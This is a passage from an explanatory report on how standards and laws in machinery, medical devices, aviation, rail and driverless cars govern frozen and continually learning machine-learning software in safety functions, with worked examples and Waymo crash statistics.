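The document applies to every type of AI and gives specific details on machine learning. According to BSI, it also considers how security threats can affect safety. Developers have to use it together with the functional safety standard for their industry. It does not replace the SIL or the rest of the safety case.

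The draft of the next IEC 61508 refers developers to TS 22440 for class II software, which makes TS 22440 more important than its status as a technical specification suggests. If the new edition of IEC 61508 appears early in 2027 and TS 22440 is late, the standard will allow neural networks only under requirements that are not yet final.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, describes a framework for the whole life of an AI system in a road vehicle, from deriving its safety requirements to collecting the evidence for its safety argument. It fills much of the gap left by ISO 26262, which does not mention AI.

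### Self-evolving safety components in EU machinery law

Standards are mostly voluntary, but a manufacturer has to comply with the law to sell a machine in the European Union. Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation explicitly covers safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

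Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves. But an independent body must assess the few products listed in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. The list includes self-evolving safety components, vehicle lifts and nail guns powered by explosive cartridges. If a self-evolving safety component is built into a machine and not sold separately, the independent body assesses only that part of the machine.

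The regulation also restricts what self-evolving control systems may do. In simplified form, the rules in Annex III are:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.
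- The machine must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data have to remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

If the excavator's manufacturer shows that the protective stop is safe at any trigger distance from 3 to 5 metres, these rules would let the software learn to use 4 metres on a busy site, but not 2 metres, even if the operator found the stops annoying. The law allows bounded adaptation in principle, while TR 5469 keeps such learning out of safety functions altogether.

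This permission may be hard to use. The independent body needs technical grounds for its decision, and the most detailed guidance available contains none for a safety function that learns in use. A manufacturer would have to develop the technical case itself, and could probably do so only for a very small range of behaviour.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term most naturally means software that keeps changing in use, in which case a frozen network that detects people would not need independent assessment on this ground. But a network's behaviour also evolves during training, and someone could read "using machine learning approaches" as including the trained network. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, an article from a trade body, treats self-evolving systems as the deciding issue in the regulation of AI in machinery, so the difference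 between the two readings could be expensive. A cautious manufacturer of a frozen component would ask an assessment body before relying on the narrow reading.

### Continued learning under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. The high-risk category includes many safety components of products that need independent assessment. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data from which the system later learns. The excavator's false-alarm button creates such a loop.

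Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn after delivery, changes do not count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance, described them in the technical documentation and included them in the first assessment. The provider must also describe how the system will continue to comply. For example, a provider could specify that a model may adjust its alarm threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, and provide evidence for the whole range. The exemption would no longer apply if the threshold moved to 0.7.

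The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act's requirements therefore no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

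| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by Section A, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The additional AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

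The rules on self-evolving components will therefore be in force for about eighteen months before the additional AI requirements have to apply. The Commission must carry over the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15, with its rule on feedback loops, but it does not have to carry over Article 43. This may make little practical difference, because the Machinery Regulation already defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan.

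Supporters and critics of the amendment disagree on whether it weakens protection. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a technology industry statement, estimates that this saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that strict requirements are a necessity rather than red tape, because AI is replacing mechanical safeguards and human judgement, so a failure can kill.

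The objection is not decisive, because the law does not simply drop the AI requirements for machinery. It obliges the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so the result depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write. The industry's figure is an estimate by an interested party. It covers the cost of duplicated paperwork but does not show whether the second assessment would have found anything.

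The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which affects operator adaptation. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, this excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance. Seat heating that learns the operator's preferences is clearly excluded. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. A learned joystick gain is meant for convenience, but if a wrong value can swing the bucket into a worker, the manufacturer cannot exclude it from the definition based on its purpose alone.

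### Aviation

A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives aircraft makers guidance on machine-learning systems that assist a human or work with one as a team. It covers only offline learning, in which developers train the model before approval and then freeze it. It excludes online learning, in which the model changes during operation.

Suppose a camera system helps pilots by marking the runway on a display. Under EASA's approach, the developers define the operating conditions, such as daylight, certain weather and certain approach angles. They then show that the training and test data represent those conditions, that the trained network performs well enough, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the version they tested. If they later retrain the network with images of snow-covered runways, they must justify the new version.

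Software on NASA's F-15 learned in flight under close supervision, but EASA's guidance gives manufacturers no established way to get approval for a neural network that learns on passenger flights.

The Digital Omnibus also tightened the link between aviation law and the AI Act. When the Commission adopts rules on AI safety components in several areas of aviation, including air traffic management, it must consider the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This leaves the detailed rules to the aviation authorities, similar to the new arrangement for the machinery sector.

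### Change plans for medical devices

American law has the clearest procedure for medical software that changes after approval. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying for permission each time. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

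Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The company wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. It would proceed as follows:

1. It describes the planned modification: retraining with images from new scanner models, without changing the intended use or the patient group.
2. It writes a modification protocol. This specifies where new data may come from, how the company will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how hospitals will receive it.
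3. It assesses the impact. More varied images may help with new scanners but make the software worse with old ones, so the company has to explain how its tests would reveal this.
4. It submits the plan to the FDA with the application for the device, and the FDA reviews both.
5. After authorisation, it retrains the model, runs the tests and records the results. If the new version passes, the company may release it. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

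The choice of tests can determine whether a new version passes. Suppose the test set contains 400 scans with bleeding, and the old version finds 372 of them, or 93%. The protocol requires the new version to find at least as many, and to miss no more than four that the old version found. The new version finds 380, or 95%, but misses nine that the old version found, so it fails despite finding more overall.

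Under most such plans, the model stays frozen until the manufacturer releases a new version. But the FDA's guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one device to another. It therefore allows a self-learning device in principle, if the manufacturer can specify the changes and the tests for them precisely enough. A plan that let the device learn without set limits would not meet this condition.

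The American plan and the AI Act's rule on predetermined changes both make the procedure for changing the software part of what the authority approves, so that not every new version needs its own approval. When a device has to keep up with new equipment, this deals with outdated evidence better than freezing the software does. But it works only if the tests can detect a bad version, and whoever writes the protocol has to anticipate what could go wrong.

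In Europe, medical devices are still subject to both device law and the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE complains that the amendment gave medical devices no relief comparable to that for machinery. The amendment does provide a smaller form of relief by allowing the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection.

### The driverless regional train

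Rail authorities approved driverless metros long before modern machine learning, because barriers and platform doors can keep people off the track. Regional lines have level crossings and open platforms, and trees can fall on the track, so a driverless train there needs a system to monitor the track. The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022 to 2024, investigated how to justify using AI for this task in a driverless regional train.

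The task is demanding because trains need a long distance to stop. A train travelling at 160 km/h and decelerating at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre, even without a delay before braking. At that distance, a person takes up very few pixels in a camera image. The system also has to ignore people who are standing safely beside the track, or the train could not keep to its timetable.

The safe.trAIn engineers developed a cycle in which a train records data but does not learn during the journey. Engineers retrain the model away from the train, and the new version goes into service only after tests and an update of the safety case. The Institution of Engineering and Technology also recommends separating data collection from changes in behaviour.

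The project developed methods for a safety case, not a train approved for regular service. Its results are evidence that engineers can describe what a rail regulator would need, but they do not show that a regulator will accept the error rate of a real neural network. EN 50716's caution about machine learning still applies to onboard software.

### Driverless cars as a counterexample

Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence against a broad ban on learned software in safety-critical functions. In cars operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, neural networks help to detect pedestrians, predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. Passengers ride without anyone at the wheel, so no driver can correct the mistake if the software overlooks a cyclist.

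Early experience gave little reason for confidence. Ladkin recounts that in March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept reclassifying her in the last five seconds before the crash. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system Volvo had built into the car. Uber's 40 test vehicles had been involved in 37 incidents in the preceding year and a half.

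The record of Waymo's cars is much better. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The method has three steps:

1. Count the driverless cars' crashes by outcome, such as any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a serious injury.
2. Estimate how often human-driven cars have crashes with the same outcome, adjusting for where the driverless cars travel.
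3. Divide both counts by miles driven and compare the rates.

The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The last figure is based on very few crashes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%.

The main weaknesses are that Waymo studied its own cars and that nobody knows exactly how many minor crashes human drivers leave unreported. Underreporting affects serious crashes less because they are harder to overlook. The miles also come from places where Waymo chose to operate, so the results may not hold on icy rural roads.

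The study could not show whether the fleet's death rate was lower than the rate on American roads, which was about 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The record of 56.7 million miles therefore supports only a weak claim about deaths, though it supports a strong one about injuries.

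Waymo's cars record unusual situations, but the company trains its networks in data centres, tests new versions in simulation and on the road, and then sends them to the fleet. The cars are therefore not evidence for learning in use. In May 2024, one of them hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix because the software had underestimated the damage such a collision would cause. Waymo corrected the software and the maps and recalled all 672 cars to install the new version.

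The 56.7 million miles also cover many software versions, so they are much weaker evidence about any single version than about the whole process of collecting cases, retraining, testing and releasing. That process has kept injuries low while the software changed repeatedly, which supports tested updates more than a ban on learned components.

The table shows where each field stood in late 2026. "Frozen" means learned software in a safety function, and "learning in use" means software that changes without a new release from the manufacturer.

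| Domain | Frozen learning allowed | Learning in use allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General functional safety (TR 5469) | Yes, for classes I and II | Only at level D, outside safety functions | Guidance only; class II needs additional evidence |
| Machinery in the EU | Yes | Yes, within limits set by the manufacturer | From 20 January 2027; independent assessment of self-evolving safety components |
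| Medical devices in the EU | Yes | Yes, for changes determined in advance | Device law applies now, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices in the US | Yes | Possible under an authorised change plan | Specified changes, tests and release procedure |
| Civil aviation in the EU | Yes, for assistance and human-AI teams | Outside EASA's 2024 guidance | Model frozen at approval; defined operating conditions |
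| Railways in Europe | Possible in principle, but hard to justify | No established route | Safety case; new evidence for each version |
| Driverless cars in the US | Yes, and in public service | No specific route; Waymo uses fixed releases | State permits, crash reports and recalls |
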